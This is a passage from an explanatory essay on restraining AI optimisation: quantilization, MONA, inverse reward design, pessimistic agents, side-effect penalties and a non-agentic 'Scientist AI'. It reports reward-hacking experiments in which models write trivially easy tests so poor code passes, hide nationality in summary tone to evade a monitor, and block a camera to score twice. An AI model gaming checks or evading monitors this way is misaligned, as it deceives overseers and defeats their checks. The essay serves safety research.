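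Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how far U can understate an action's value. Otherwise the source's proposals might look harmless on average only because large hidden benefits cancel out large hidden harms. Selecting by U could then keep the harms and lose the benefits.

Carey tested the method on three simple games with flawed scores. In pinball, for example, a program could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers that learned from human play did better on the true objective than reinforcement learning in all three games. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in a game about a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only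 game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The programs had to estimate the distribution of human play from a limited number of games, so errors in that estimate may explain the gap between theory and practice.

### Rewarding only steps that an overseer can judge

Harmful plans made of ordinary-looking steps are also a problem for reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on small grid games with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Training raised the visible reward but not the safety score, and sometimes lowered the safety score. The models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. Larger models, different prompts and more encouragement to explore did not solve the problem.

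Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a later result also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, so a system can learn a long plan that no person understands. MONA instead gives each step only its own immediate reward, plus an approval score from an overseer who must predict, before seeing the outcome, how useful the step will be later.

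In one MONA experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rated the tests for correctness but ignored how thorough they were. Suppose that easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and that the code then earns 1.0 on easy tests but 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.9 with easy tests and 1.5 with thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.9 either way, so training does not favour easy tests.

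The results matched this reasoning. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on tests the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better code, although both had the same rater.

In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way stopped mentioning nationality but still used it, by describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA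 scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the swap made no difference.

The third experiment used a small grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using the original researchers' published data, that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera to score twice 91.5 percent of the time. An agent trained with MONA never did this and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

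Those figures are for an overseer with perfect judgement. Heath replaced that overseer with simple models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run the agent still never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. The lack of camera-blocking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at everything has few chances to cheat. Heath's training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and most used a single random seed. The original team found that moderately inaccurate approval could still work if training took slightly more of the future into account.

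If the overseer bases approval on actual outcomes, training can again reward a plan that nobody understands. In a further version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision from each summary, and the result determined the approval score. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary.

MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making the steps small enough for people to evaluate. Those steps might have to be very small for a very capable system, and nobody knows how small.

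MONA doesn't require the overseer to think of a step first. People can often see why a proposal is useful even when they could not have made it themselves, so MONA should allow more discovery than a list of permitted plans. But it rules out steps whose value becomes clear only later. Farquhar and colleagues think Move 37 would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to achieve this way. MONA would probably also rule out Thompson's tone-detecting circuit, because nobody could have explained in advance why its unconnected cells were worth keeping.

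The MONA paper does not recommend the method for current systems, on the grounds that people can usually still detect and correct the damage. It proposes developing MONA before systems are strong enough to need it.

### Caution about unfamiliar situations

Another approach is to let a system search freely where people have tested its objective and make it careful elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot called Rob. Its designer, Alice, expects it to cross grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and avoiding grass. If Rob later encounters lava, which Alice's reward doesn't cover, it may drive straight through if it follows the reward literally.

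Inverse reward design treats the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, given the places where she tested it. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a particular U if it produces behaviour that she likes in those places:

probability of writing U, given V ∝ exp(β × average V of the behaviour that U produces in testing)

The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to estimate how likely each version of V is. There was no lava in testing, so a V that heavily penalises lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it.

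Suppose a robot loses one point for each square it crosses. The direct route has ten squares, three of them lava, and a detour has sixteen squares and no lava. If lava is harmless, the routes score −10 and −16, so the direct one is better. If the robot loses ten more points for each lava square, they score −40 and −16. A cautious robot that compares the worst cases takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes other ways to be cautious, such as comparing each state with a familiar baseline.

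Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where it worked substantially better than following the reward literally. In some versions the robot had no lava detector and still avoided the lava, because its raw sensor readings were unlike any from testing. The method could also help in the hospital example, because an emergency department with an empty register would be unlike anything the managers had tested. The system could then treat zero recorded waiting as an unreliable sign of success.

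A system has to notice that something is unfamiliar and judge it correctly. Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models on a game in which the lava changes position. The best possible score was about 40, but GPT-5-mini averaged about −34 and the best of the models about −7. In examples of its reasoning, GPT-5-mini recognised the lava but misjudged whether it was lined up with the safe gap.

A high safety score can be misleading too. In another game, the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect score for not resisting shutdown. It had mistaken the square that triggered the shutdown for an object to collect and walked straight onto it.

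Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter gave a stronger guarantee in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent considers many models of how the world works and gives each a probability. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 99 percent. It then looks for the plan with the best result under the worst of these models. If a human mentor seems likely to do better than that, the agent lets the mentor decide.

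In some of the agent's models, the world matches everything people have observed, but all reward ends forever the first time a particular event happens. If the event has never happened, no past observation can contradict such a model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore avoids causing the event, even if its designers never thought of it. Cohen and Hutter prove that this holds with high probability, and that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often.

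The guarantee covers unprecedented events whether they are good or bad, so the agent would leave the first cure for a disease to the mentor, as it would the first escape of an engineered virus. The proof also assumes an idealised agent with unlimited computing power whose models include the true description of the world.

Side-effect penalties are less strict, because they allow new actions that leave most other things unchanged. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli measured how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. The agent then maximises:

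U − λ × (average change in its ability to pursue the other goals)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a robot can reach a door in eight steps by shoving a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out, or in ten steps by walking round it. If trapping the crate changes the robot's other abilities by 5 on average, and λ is 1, the short route scores −13 and the long one −10. If λ is only 0.1, the short route scores −8.5, which is higher than the long route's score.

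The goals in the penalty don't have to resemble what people care about. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reported in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that preserving the agent's ability to pursue one randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects in a simulated world of cell patterns, and that the agent still completed its tasks.

A badly designed penalty can cause new problems. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under some penalties, the robot collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on avoids this.

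A penalty strong enough to prevent unforeseen large changes would probably strongly discourage beneficial ones too. A cure for cancer, for example, would change how long people live, where they work and what hospitals do. One compromise is to let the system propose the cure and leave people to carry it out, but then they have to judge its effects themselves.

### Systems that explain without pursuing goals

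In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts instead of acting, and has no goals of its own. One part generates theories to explain its observations and gives each a probability. Another part answers questions by combining the theories' predictions. The system treats a sentence in its training text as something a person wrote for some reason, so it doesn't have to assume that the sentence is true.

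Bengio and colleagues suggest using it for scientific research and as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and people would set a limit above which it blocks the action. Suppose that there are three theories about the effects of a new chemical:

| Theory | Probability | Chance of serious harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks down quickly | 90% | 0.1% |
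| It builds up in soil | 9% | 10% |
| It damages the ozone layer | 1% | 90% |

The overall chance of harm is about 1.9 percent, so a limit of 1 percent would block the chemical, even though it is almost harmless under the most likely theory. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues studied a more cautious rule, which uses the most worrying theory that is still plausible. Both rules work only if a person or the system has thought of the ozone theory.

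This method might lose fewer discoveries than the others, since the system could still produce surprising explanations and suggest experiments. People would lose designs that nobody can explain well enough to predict their effects. They would also have to run the experiments themselves, which is often the slow part of research.

One objection is that a person can turn a predictor into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then takes that action. Someone who asks a predictor which of ten million plans would most reduce recorded waiting times may also get the plan to stop registering patients. Asking about harm as well would help, if the answer is reliable even for a plan that ranked first in such a large search.

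Gwern Branwen makes an economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A system that can act will often be more useful than one that only advises, because it doesn't wait for people. It can also learn faster by choosing its own experiments. Branwen therefore expects agents to replace tools even where tools are safer. Bengio's guardrail partly answers this objection because it would let people use agents under supervision, but it would need to be quick enough to check every action.

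A third doubt is whether a large predictor would really have no goals. Its predictions can influence events, as when a forecast that a bank will fail causes customers to withdraw their money. If training rewarded the system for forecasts that came true after people had read them, it could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping the system's training separate from the effects of its answers. Their paper is a research plan and doesn't report experiments with a working system. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

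### Whether restraint is the right approach

Some people think that restrictions can't make a very capable system safe. According to a page summary on Arbital, an agent is truly safe only if it chooses to follow its programmer's wishes when nothing limits its abilities. On this view, restrictions cover only the dangers their designers understood, and a superintelligence would have options they didn't understand. A system that shared people's values would reject harmful options itself and remain free to use good ones that nobody had foreseen, so it would give up no discoveries.

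It is hard to know whether a system has the right values. A small error in V matters little when a system chooses among a few ordinary plans, but it can decide the result of a search through billions. People would also rely on the system's behaviour in situations they had never tested, which is the problem restrictions were meant to reduce. The two approaches can work together, because a limit such as a small step size or a side-effect penalty would give people more time to discover that a system's values were slightly wrong.

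Competition may prevent people from using either approach carefully. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where each team can move faster by taking less care. In their model, more teams usually means more danger, and so does better information about rivals, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take less care. A company that accepts one of these limits may lose customers or investors to a competitor that does not.

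Restrictions don't always make a product worse, however. The model trained with MONA wrote better code than the unrestricted one, and in Gao's experiments stopping optimisation early gave better answers than continuing. When U is a poor measure of V, a restriction can improve the results that customers care about. The competitive pressure is worst where buyers see only U, such as a benchmark score, or where the harm falls on other people, as it did with CFCs.

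Developers could also apply different limits to different work. A system that searches for proofs can explore freely if its only output is proofs and a computer checks them. The same system would need much tighter limits if it were running a laboratory or a power grid. This approach would preserve most discoveries in mathematics but fewer in medicine, where the valuable results require action in the world.

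Others argue that nobody should build a superintelligence yet. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and Bengio signed, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support for building one and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This view gets some support from how limited the evidence for the remedies above is. That evidence comes from small games, proofs about idealised systems, and language models far weaker than a superintelligence.

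A ban would delay the benefits too, though not all of them, because researchers could still use narrower systems, such as those that designed the new antibiotics. A ban would also be hard to enforce if better methods made superintelligent systems cheaper to build, and governments might need the kind of surveillance that worries critics of Bostrom's proposals.

How much delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. About 60 million people die each year, and even a superintelligence could prevent only some of those deaths at first. If a year's delay reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, on average. A reduction of a tenth of a point would save about 8 million, and more people than that could easily die because of the delay. Counting future generations would favour delay much more strongly.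 Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much safer one more year of research would make the first superintelligence.
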